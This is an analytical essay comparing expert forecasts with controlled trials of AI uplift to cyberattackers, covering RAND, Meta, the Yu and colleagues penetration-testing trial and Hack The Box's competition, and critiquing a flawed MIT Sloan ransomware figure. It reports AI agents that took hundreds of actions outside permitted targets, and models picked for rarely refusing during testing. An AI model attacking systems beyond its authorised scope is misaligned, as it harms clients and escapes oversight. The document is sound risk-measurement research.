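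Experts have overestimated what people achieve with a given model and underestimated how good the next models will be, which bias their estimates in opposite directions. The first error could easily be larger for a chatbot that advises a beginner, but the second may be larger for an agent that carries out the attack, because the result depends less on how well a person uses it. We can't infer much from either error about how many criminals will use the agents or how much damage they will do. The challenges that RAND reused also had no defenders fighting back.

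No published study seems to have scored experts' advance predictions of a cyber trial. The summary of the RAND trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) mentions no such forecasts. Collecting them would take little work compared with running the trial, since the organisers would only have to question a panel before the results come out. They would need at least three predictions: how many participants succeed without AI, how many succeed with it, and how often the model succeeds alone. With the first two, they could separate a wrong baseline from a wrong estimate of uplift, as in the biology study. The third would show whether the experts had misjudged the model or the people using it.

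## What controlled studies of attackers have found

RAND came closest to measuring cyber uplift for low-skilled attackers, in a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned.

### RAND's trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues set security challenges for 157 people and randomly gave half of them access to AI. The challenges formed three chains, each simulating an attack from start to finish, and covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The participants ranged from novices to "technical" people, some of whom had a background in security. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People used them as chatbots and had to act on the advice themselves.

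In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates on those chains can't show whether AI gave no help or gave some help but not enough to finish.

Only the easiest chain left much room for a difference between participants with and without AI. Access to AI raised its completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. RAND's summary omits the control groups' completion rates and the confidence intervals, so these gains are hard to use in a risk model. An 18-point gain means that AI made success 4.6 times as likely if 5% of novices finished without it, but only 1.3 times as likely if 60% did.

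The missing rates also make the comparison between the two groups harder to interpret, because technical participants may already have been close to 100% without AI. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may narrow the gap between weaker and stronger participants, as other studies have found. They may be right, but an easy task can produce the same pattern.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, which can hide some of the benefit. Suppose two of ten novices finish without AI, in four hours each. With AI, the same two finish in two hours each, and two others who would have failed finish in six hours each. The average is still four hours, so AI appears to save no time even though it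 helped all four.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. In a risk model, onboarding uplift would probably raise the number of attackers and attempts more than the chance that a given attempt succeeds. In line with this, RAND recommends that AI companies try to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that security teams prepare for more persistent attackers. But if few novices reached the later questions, the trial had little data on whether AI would have helped with those.

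The models also refused requests from half of the people with AI. Of those people, 40% (about a fifth of everyone with AI) had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on. SaferAI's panel and the worm survey's respondents were both asked about attackers with unrestricted access, who could be expected to gain more.

### Whether beginners gain more

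Meta found a similar pattern two years earlier, with equally weak statistical support. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested the company's Llama 3 405B model with 62 employees. Half were specialists in offensive security, and the others had technical jobs but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the search engine and the model.

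With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The specialists completed 6% fewer phases with it and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

Everyone used the model second, so the study can't separate the model's effect from that of an hour's practice. Randomizing the order would have dealt with this. Wan and colleagues mention the practice effect, along with two problems that would have made the model look worse. Some sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to see complete output. They acknowledge that their test could detect only large effects, but still call the uplift negligible, which is a stronger conclusion than the data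 support.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, used a better design to study reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws, and defenders do it to analyse malware. The researchers gave 24 experts and 24 novices two programs of similar difficulty in random order, with AI available for one of them, chosen at random. Participants could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

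Each participant explained in writing how to extract a secret from the program. Two researchers scored each explanation out of eight, and the team divided the score by the time taken. Novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.03) of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded averages. The experts' average hardly changed.

| Study | Measure | Effect of AI on beginners | Effect of AI on more skilled people |
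|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Share completing the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Speed of those who finished | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Wan and colleagues | Phases completed in an hour | +22% | −6% |
| Basque and colleagues | Understanding gained per minute | +98% | No significant change |

The groups in the table aren't defined the same way in every study. Meta's "novices" were technical staff at a software company, whom RAND might have counted as technical participants. Still, the difference between less and more experienced groups is in the same direction in each study, which is some reason to think that chatbots helped beginners more.

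Basque and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and concluded that the novices had reached expert level. But with 24 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Points per minute is also an odd measure of what an attacker gains. Participants decided when to stop, so someone who stopped after scoring three points in 30 minutes would get 0.10 points per minute, while someone who worked out the whole program in 100 minutes would get 0.08. A real attacker needs the complete solution, so the second person would be more dangerous. AI could therefore double the rate without doubling the number of people who can break into a system.

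The models were most useful for recognising standard algorithms. They correctly named 85% of such functions, compared with 66% for people. They were much less useful for finding flaws. According to a summary from EURECOM, a French research school whose staff took part in the study, participants looked for nonexistent flaws suggested by the AI in about 20% of sessions, and spent up to twice as long on these. The feature that searched for vulnerabilities was the only one associated with worse understanding. People may have turned to it because they were already stuck, but experts also told the researchers they didn't trust it.

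### Agents on RAND's challenges

Meta also let Llama 3 work alone on a simulated ransomware attack, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed in 85 runs. By 2026, agents were far better at this. In RAND's retest of the challenges from the human trial, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The people in the trial had been given eight hours, while Claude Code needed less than an hour for each challenge and cost less than $20 in all.

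In the retest, RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, using simple prompts and stepping in only when a process got stuck. The retest therefore measured what the agent could do with very little help. It was not a second randomised trial comparing novices with and without the agent. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This seems likely, but no novice tried, and a novice might not notice that a process was stuck or know what to do about it.

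The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show which change mattered more. If the newer models made the difference, the trial may have accurately measured uplift in 2025. If running the models as agents made the difference, the 2025 models could already have provided far more uplift than the trial found, because attackers could have run them as agents too. RAND could find out by running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges.

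In one case, a model built on progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. The time and cost of that run are therefore too low as estimates for a fresh attack. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that if a company cleans up only partly after a break-in, an agent may be able to continue from where the last attacker stopped.

The targets were passive, so Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. They note that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

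### Experienced testers with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, a trial published in November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). They matched participants into 20 pairs by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same simulated company network, most of which they could reach only by first breaking into its outer part.

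The AI was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused during authorised testing. They also ran the agent once by itself. The score is the sum of points for each weakness a participant demonstrated, from one for minor information to eight for complete control of a system.

| | Without AI | With AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
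| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in 2,500. Reaching the internal network is probably the best measure of a successful attack here, and people with AI did it more than four times as often as those without it.

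This result doesn't fit the earlier pattern, in which skilled people gained little. Thirteen people in each group had sustained experience of independent testing or more, and only one in each group was at the lowest of the four experience levels. Several differences from the earlier trials could explain the larger effect. The AI could carry out the work itself, the model was newer and rarely refused, and the task was long and open-ended, so even professionals had plenty of room to improve. The trial had no novices, so it can't show whether they would have gained even more.

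The gap also depends heavily on this network. Of the 13 people with AI who got inside, 12 used the same entry point. Two of the three who got in without AI used a different route, which didn't work for anyone with AI. If the common entry point had been missing, the AI group might have done little better than the group without AI. Twenty pairs are enough to establish that the agent helped on this network, but the size of the effect could be very different on another.

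Yu and colleagues argue that people and AI together got further than either did alone. In their records, one participant insisted on a broader search after the agent reported that it had run out of options, and the agent went on to reach the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

However, a single run of the agent alone is weak support for this argument. An agent with the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people who used it would still fail 35% of the time. The agent also scored higher than the average for people with AI. The researchers would need perhaps 20 solo runs to find out how much the people contributed.

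A penetration tester who attacks systems outside the agreed scope may break the law or disrupt a client's business. People with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions, compared with 8 by people without it, although four people took 87% of the 505. Criminals have no agreed scope, so this is less of a drawback for them, though stray activity could still give them away.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) also compares people with agents. At a university-level contest, 41 participants worked with AI while several agents attempted the same new challenges alone. This comparison can show what a person adds to an agent, but measuring uplift requires people working without AI.

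### Hack The Box's competition

The largest comparison is also the least controlled. It comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day competition run in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training and hosts hacking exercises. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's briefing for security executives, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. Every team had attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

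Hack The Box's headline figure is that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others. Its briefing also contains figures that suggest a smaller gap:

| | Human-only teams | Teams with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge | 441 of 958 (46%) | 87 of 120 (72.5%) | 1.6 |
| Share of challenges solved by those teams | 16% | 27% | 1.7 |

The briefing gives 73.3% for the AI teams in the first row, but 87 out of 120 is 72.5%. Multiplying the two rows suggests that the average team with AI solved about 20% of the challenges and the average human-only team about 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

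The figure of 3.2 is higher because Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged these ratios. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 5% and 1% solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 5, so the average is 3.5, even though the AI teams solved only 2.1 times as many challenges. Hack The Box uses this method to stop the most popular challenges from dominating the result. But the method gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved, and it biases the average upwards. If AI teams did twice as well on one challenge and half as well on another, the average ratio would be 1.25 instead of 1.

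A bigger problem is that the teams chose which group to join instead of being assigned at random. Hack The Box calls the event a controlled comparison because every team faced the same challenges, but teams that set up an agent before a competition may be more skilled or more committed than teams that just turn up. More than half of the human-only teams that made an attempt solved nothing.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 competition had accounts for AI agents, and that 33 of them finished in the top 100. Agents were present in 17 of the top 25 teams. The agents may have helped those teams, but Hack The Box says AI appears most often alongside strong practitioners, and doesn't claim that it caused their success.

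Self-selection could also explain why the advantage in NeuroGrid fell from 3.2 across all teams to 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. Hack The Box takes this to mean that AI helps weaker teams more, which would agree with the RAND and Meta results. But looking only at the best teams also removes the casual ones, and if most of those were in the human-only group, the gap would shrink even if AI helped everyone equally. If Hack The Box applied the cut-off to each group separately, the top 5% of the 120-team group is only six teams.

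The reported effects of AI on speed are hard to reconcile. Hack The Box's briefing says that teams with AI were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, and about four times as fast in the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says that teams with AI were marginally slower on average. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because their agents got stuck in loops. The figures may cover different sets of teams, but the accounts don't define the sets well enough to tell. All three report that AI gave the best teams a large speed advantage.

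The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with AI solved 32. Hack The Box treats this as evidence that top human experts are still ahead. But there were 958 human-only teams and only 120 with AI, and the best team from the larger group will usually win even if the two groups are equally good on average.

Hack The Box could get much better evidence from a future competition by asking which teams want to use an AI agent and then randomly choosing which of them may. The teams not chosen would be a fair control group because they had wanted AI just as much.

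## Comparing expert estimates with experiments

RAND's trial found almost no statistically significant uplift, while SaferAI's nine experts expected AI to make ransomware considerably more damaging. The experts estimated how much more an experienced gang would achieve with AI, and RAND counted how many individuals finished a set of exercises, so the trial does not refute the experts' estimates.

Researchers don't agree on what "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

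### Points and ratios

Risk models need ratios. Murray and colleagues define *efficacy uplift* as the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it. *Volume uplift* is the total number of attempts by all attackers with AI, divided by the total without it. Trials often report a gain in percentage points instead, and converting it requires the control group's success rate:

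*ratio = (control rate + gain) / control rate*

The table converts a gain of 18 points, which is what RAND's novices achieved on the easiest chain.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Share of failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 4.6 | 19% |
| 20% | 38% | 1.9 | 23% |
| 40% | 58% | 1.45 | 30% |
| 60% | 78% | 1.3 | 45% |
| 80% | 98% | 1.2 | 90% |

When the starting rate is higher, an 18-point increase gives a smaller ratio, but it means AI prevents a larger share of the failures. The same increase can therefore look large or small, depending on the scale.

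Knowing the control rate doesn't solve the problem of applying a result to other attackers. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 3 of 20 experienced testers reached the internal network without AI and 13 of 20 did with it. Suppose an analyst wants to apply this to SaferAI's ransomware gang, which gets into a firm 60% of the time without AI, or to a weaker attacker who succeeds 5% of the time. The analyst has to assume that some measure of the effect stays the same:

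| What stays the same | Gang (60% without AI) | Weaker attacker (5% without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 50 points | 110% | 55% |
| 4.3 times the success rate | 260% | 22% |
| 59% of failures prevented | 84% | 61% |
| 10.5 times the odds (successes per failure) | 94% | 36% |

The two impossible answers for the gang are easy to reject, but all four answers for the weaker attacker are possible, and they differ by almost a factor of three. The trial can't show which of the four to use, because it covered only one network and one fairly skilled group.

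The result of a single-step trial also needs converting before it can be compared with an estimate for a whole attack. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.3 at each of five steps, the whole attack succeeds about 3.7 times as often (1.3⁵).

Time savings are even harder to convert into numbers of attacks. RAND's novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but a gang that hacks 2.2 times faster won't necessarily attack 2.2 times as many firms. If hacking takes up 30% of its time and the rest is spent negotiating and moving money, the gang can carry out only about 1.2 times as many attacks.

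### Which results match

The next table lists three sets of expert estimates, followed by the main experiments.

| Study | Attackers or participants | AI | Safeguards | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues (estimate) | OC3 ransomware gang | Imaginary models defined by benchmark tasks | None | Number of gangs, attempts, success, damage | 2025 |
| Halstead and Righetti (estimate) | Attackers from OC1 to OC5 | Imaginary model that helps write elite exploits | None | Chance of a major worm, damage | July 2025 to January 2026 |
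| Parry and colleagues (estimate) | Biology beginners | Chatbots in the trial below | Safety classifiers off | Share completing laboratory tasks | 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 biology beginners | Leading chatbots | Safety classifiers off | Share completing laboratory tasks | June to August 2025 |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced programmers | Mostly Cursor with Claude | Not relevant | Time per task | Early 2025 |
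| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Leading chatbots | On | Attack chains completed, time | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| NeuroGrid, reported by Help Net Security | 1,078 teams, not randomly assigned | Agents with human oversight | Depended on the model | Challenges solved | November 2025 |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Agent with minimal oversight | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Public versions | Challenges solved, time, cost | April 2026 models |
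| Yu and colleagues | 40 experienced testers | Claude Code with a DeepSeek model | Rarely refused | Weaknesses demonstrated, network access | Published November 2026 |

An experiment can test the size of an estimated effect only if the experiment and the estimate involve similar people, similar AI and the same outcome. If these differ somewhat, comparing the direction of the effect may still be fair.

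| Estimate | Experiment | What can be compared | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the biology trial | Hong and colleagues | Size | Forecasters predicted the trial's own result |
| Forecasts of METR's programming trial | Becker and colleagues | Size | Forecasters predicted the trial's own result |
| SaferAI's panel on getting into a firm | Yu and colleagues | Direction | Both involve skilled attackers and few refusals, but the targets and baselines differ |
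| SaferAI's nine scenarios on which attackers gain most | Aguirre and colleagues | Direction, weakly | Both compare skill levels, but the trial covers only the lower ones |
| SaferAI's panel on getting into a firm | Aguirre and colleagues | Neither | A gang with unrestricted AI differs too much from individuals whose chatbots refuse requests |
| SaferAI's panel on the number of gangs and damage | All of them | Neither | No experiment measured these |
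| Worm survey | Aguirre and colleagues | Neither | Eight hours of exercises can't stand in for three months of writing an elite exploit |

Only two pairs of expert estimates and experiments allow a comparison of size, and neither involves cyberattacks. The results from SaferAI's panel and the trial of experienced testers can be compared only by direction, and both indicate that AI makes break-ins more likely to succeed. SaferAI's nine scenarios, most of them based on simulated experts, show no consistent relationship between an attacker's skill and the uplift in risk. RAND's novices appeared to gain more from AI than its technical participants, but the difference is too uncertain to contradict this.

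### What a null result can show

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that AI had little effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. RAND had just under 80 people in each group. Suppose 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it:

1. If AI had no effect and everyone had a 30% chance, the gap between two groups of 80 would still vary by luck. Its standard error would be √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 80), or 7.2 points.
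2. At the usual 5% level, the measured gap has to reach 1.96 × 7.2 = 14.2 points to count as significant.
3. With true rates of 20% and 40%, the measured gap will vary around 20 points, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 80 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 80), or 7.1 points.
4. The 14.2-point bar is 0.82 standard errors below 20, so the measured gap will clear it about 79% of the time.

Even a trial of this size would therefore miss a doubling of the success rate about one time in five. Small changes to the assumptions make it much weaker:

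| Trial | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 80 per group, rise from 20% to 40% | 79% |
| The same, but a quarter of the control group secretly benefits from AI | 53% |
| The same, but with 40 per group | 50% |
| The same, but at the 0.5% level | 48% |
| 80 per group, rise from 20% to 30% | 31% |

Analysing novices and technical people separately cuts the sample to roughly 40 per group. Showing that novices gain *more* than technical people is even harder. With 40 people in each of the four groups and the same success rates, the two gains would have to differ by about 28 points to be significant. In RAND's trial they differed by 13. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the 0.5% level for new causal claims. That level protects against false alarms, but a safety researcher may worry more about missing a real danger.

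A bad guess about the baseline can also leave a trial with too little power. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. They calculated that, with this baseline, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

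The confidence interval is more informative than the verdict of "not significant". If 24 of 80 people succeed in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so a doubling is unlikely. If the task is harder and only 4 of 80 succeed in each group, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.9, which can't rule out almost a fourfold increase. The result on the harder task looks more precise in percentage points, at plus or minus 7 instead of 14, but a risk model multiplies ratios, so the interval for the ratio is the relevant one.

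Even if none of 80 people with AI completes a hard task, such as one of RAND's harder chains, the true success rate could be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, at least 370 of the 10,000 or more OC2 hackers that the worm survey's respondents assumed would succeed.

### Problems with running the trials

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running uplift studies in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and education. The median study the interviewees discussed had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, has about a 63% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. Like other power calculations, this one assumes that the trial otherwise goes to plan.

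One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update. A three-month study may therefore test several different products. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. The biology trial tested such a mixture, because participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, out of 39 sessions.

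People also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected that someone who had never used AI would gain little from it at first but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training, but some of those with AI still hardly used it. Heavier users were not significantly better at growing cells, so getting people to use AI more may not be enough to improve their results. A panel that imagines competent users will expect more uplift than a trial of beginners finds.

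People in the control group can use AI despite being told not to, which makes the measured effect too small. The biology trial blocked chatbots on its laptops and its network, and only four of the 76 people in the control group reported occasionally using AI tools to study. A ban on AI is harder to enforce in other settings. *Skill or Shortcut?*, Carnegie Mellon CyLab's report on changes in a security competition, uses activity logs from 2026 to show that some participants used AI agents, in some cases breaking the rules badly enough for disqualification. Paskov and colleagues note that paying people for success makes them try harder, as real attackers would, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

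Realism may be the most serious problem for cyber studies. The researcher on the cybersecurity study wondered whether its simulated environments resembled real networks closely enough for the uplift to matter. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route of attack doesn't rule it out on others. Participants are also unrepresentative, because researchers can't recruit a random sample of criminals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls a truly representative population "probably impossible" for this kind of study, and says researchers should also study uplift to groups. Most trials test people one at a time, whereas SaferAI's gang has ten members who can divide up the work.

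Experiments can use more realistic targets. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* used a live university network of about 8,000 machines, on which its agent outperformed nine of ten professionals. But it compared the agent with the professionals, so the result doesn't show how much better they would have done with the agent's help.

### Should experiments override experts?

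The case for trusting experiments over expert estimates is strong where both exist. Forecasters overestimated the effect of AI in the biology trial and got its direction wrong in METR's programming trial. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews the gap between expected and measured gains, drawing on trials of coding assistants, tools that write doctors' notes, and systems that support clinical decisions.

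But a small trial shouldn't completely replace a reasonable prior estimate, even for the quantity it measured. Suppose someone shared the biology forecasters' view that AI would multiply success by 2.25, and was 90% sure that the true figure was between 1 and 5. The trial measured 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A standard way to combine the two figures is to average their logarithms, giving more weight to the more precise one. The prior estimate gets 60% of the weight and the trial gets 40%, for a combined ratio of about 1.5. A trial four times as large with the same result would get 72% of the weight and lower the combined ratio to about 1.1.

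This works only if both figures describe the same thing. RAND's trial is good evidence against a claim that most novices with a 2025 chatbot could complete a difficult attack chain in a day, but it provides no evidence about whether the number of ransomware gangs will double. An analyst who cut every factor in SaferAI's model because of RAND's result would be replacing expert judgement with their own guess about how far the result applies elsewhere.

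### Do experiments age too fast?

RAND published its trial in May 2026, about nine and a half months after the newest models in it came out. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that Help Net Security reported, the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably had become about four times as long by then. A month later, Sperisen and colleagues reported that agents could solve all the challenges. The trial is therefore badly out of date as evidence that novices can't carry out such attacks with AI.

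Some results of a trial stay valid longer than others, though. If models keep improving, a finding that AI helped will usually remain true, at least until defences or safeguards catch up, while a finding that it didn't help can become outdated with the next release. The success rate without AI should also change slowly. Records of where people got stuck help researchers guess which new abilities would matter.

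Expert estimates also go out of date. The worm survey's dates for elite exploits did so within months. SaferAI's estimates are somewhat less prone to this because they apply to capability levels rather than named models, but they still depend on the state of crime and defence in 2025.

Rapid ageing is therefore a reason to repeat experiments rather than ignore them. But repeated experiments can hide the total increase in uplift, because each will tend to compare a new model with the previous one. If six releases in a row each make attackers 1.3 times as successful, every study will report modest uplift while success rises nearly fivefold (1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8). One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem.

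### A better test

A more useful trial would be designed together with the expert panel. The organisers would randomly assign people at several skill levels to three groups:

- **No AI.** This group gives the baseline, for as long as people are willing to join it.
- **An older agent.** The organisers keep a copy of a downloadable model and use it unchanged in every round, which prevents the boiling-frog problem.
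- **The newest agent.** The organisers fix its version for the whole round and, if the developer agrees, switch off its refusals, because the risk models assume unrestricted access.

They would also have the newest agent attempt the same targets alone, as in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, but repeat the run at least 20 times. Some targets should have active defenders, since agents already beat RAND's passive ones.

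Before the first session, each expert would predict every group's success rate, with a range, and a third party would hold the predictions until the trial ended. The experts should see the full trial plan. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) found that AI models' forecasts of trial results were more accurate when the trial's protocol was longer, and the same may be true of people. The models' forecasts were also much more accurate than predicting no effect or predicting the average effect from other papers. The organisers could compare the experts' predictions with all three kinds of forecast. If the experts weren't more accurate, there would be little reason to think they had special insight.

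The experts would also answer a question from a risk model, such as how often an OC3 gang using this agent would breach a firm. They would say in advance how their answer would change if the trial found that AI multiplied success by 1, 2 or 4. An expert whose answer wouldn't change for any of these results considers the trial irrelevant to the risk, and the organisers would want to know why before paying for it. One of Paskov's interviewees similarly suggested registering expectations about a study's real-world implications before seeing its results.

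The trial would have to be larger than most trials so far. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% with 80% power takes about 290 people per group. Organisers could use fewer people by giving each person several targets and randomly choosing which ones they attack with AI, as METR did with its programmers' tasks. They should also publish the number of successes in every group, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they need.

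The agent-only runs are cheap enough to repeat whenever a major model comes out, and the human trial could run every six months. With three groups and three skill levels, each expert would make nine predictions per round, or 36 over two years, although one surprisingly good model could throw off all nine predictions in a round. If a panel's forecasts were repeatedly too high for people and too low for agents, the organisers could adjust its next forecasts and check whether that made them more accurate.

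## Who the experts are and what they stand to gain

If a panel's forecasts keep missing in the same direction, its members may have a financial reason to lean that way. But experts with nothing to gain can also miss in the same direction, because they have all seen the same part of the evidence or because the organisers recruited mostly people who already held one view. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would remove only the financial bias.

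Experts who see only some attacks can seem biased when they aren't. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in a year, 200 of them with AI. The attacks with AI succeed 10% of the time and the others 5%. Companies call in incident responders only after a successful attack, so the responders see 20 attacks with AI and 40 without. AI played a part in a third of their cases but only a fifth of all attacks. Someone who relied on their experience would overestimate how many attacks use AI, even though the responders counted correctly.

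### Eighty per cent of ransomware

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT Sloan and two employees of Safe Security, a company that sells cyber risk software, wrote the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to groups that use AI. The executive summary made the much stronger claim that AI "drives" 80% of attacks.

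Siegel and colleagues counted attacks by group. They classed the ransomware gang LockBit as an AI user, so they included all 815 of its 2024 attacks in the total, without saying which ones involved AI or what the AI did. This method treats a gang that once used a chatbot to polish an email the same as one that automates its break-ins.

Their evidence that the gangs used AI at all was weak. For LockBit and three others, they cite US government advisories, which they list in their references as overviews of the groups. For Akira, they cite a web page with a prediction in its title, that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which isn't evidence of what it did in 2024. FunkSec, the smallest of the eight groups behind the headline figure, is the only one with a source whose title describes it as already using AI. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the 2017 worms WannaCry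 and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks.

The percentage itself has a further problem, which shows up when the attacks in the paper's own table are added together:

| Attacks | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups in the headline figure | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 |
| All ten groups in the table | 2,751 | 2,811 |

Siegel and colleagues give the total number of recorded ransomware attacks as 2,811, which is exactly the 2024 total for these ten groups. The 80.83% therefore seems to be eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten, with every other ransomware gang left out. The table's heading also describes all ten as associated with AI, so applying that label consistently would have given 100%.

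Even a correct figure would not have measured uplift, because a gang that uses AI in every attack might have carried out just as many attacks without it. The eight groups' attacks rose by only ten, or 0.4%, between 2023 and 2024. Police action or competition between gangs could have hidden an effect of AI, but the paper has no baseline that would show it.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) describes security researchers' reactions to the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "almost complete nonsense" and said it labelled almost every major ransomware group an AI user without evidence. Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, said the claim was also untrue. Marcus Hutchins said he laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the methodology.

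Beaumont's evidence came from responding to incidents. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his point that attackers still mostly get in by familiar routes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. That is a good argument against calling the attacks AI-driven, but a weaker one that the gangs used no AI, since an investigator who finds a stolen password often can't tell what tools helped to steal it or what the gang did with the data afterwards. Beaumont also said that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", which soon became too strong a claim. By July 2026, *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) had described extortion groups using AI to gain leverage over their victims.

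MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. It also removed references to the paper from Church's article *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Michael Siegel, the first author, told reporters that the main points were that ransomware gangs are using more AI, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. These are reasonable points, but the paper had already given a figure for the gangs' use of AI, to two decimal places.

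Safe Security stood to gain from the result. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven risk measurement and supports this by citing a page about Safe Security's own product. This doesn't prove that anyone inflated the figure on purpose, and people with no product to sell also make counting mistakes. But a company has less reason to double-check a number that helps it sell, and the MIT name probably made readers less likely to check it too. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the gangs were deploying agents able to run whole campaigns. He named Safe Security as a co-author of the study, so his readers knew the company had helped produce the number.

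### One answer worth a billion dollars

Cybercrime statistics had a reputation for exaggeration long before language models. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research examined estimates of how much money people lose to online crime. They found that most surveys got more than half of their total from a handful of answers, sometimes only one or two.

Such a survey scales up what respondents report:

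*estimated total = (population / number of respondents) × sum of reported losses*

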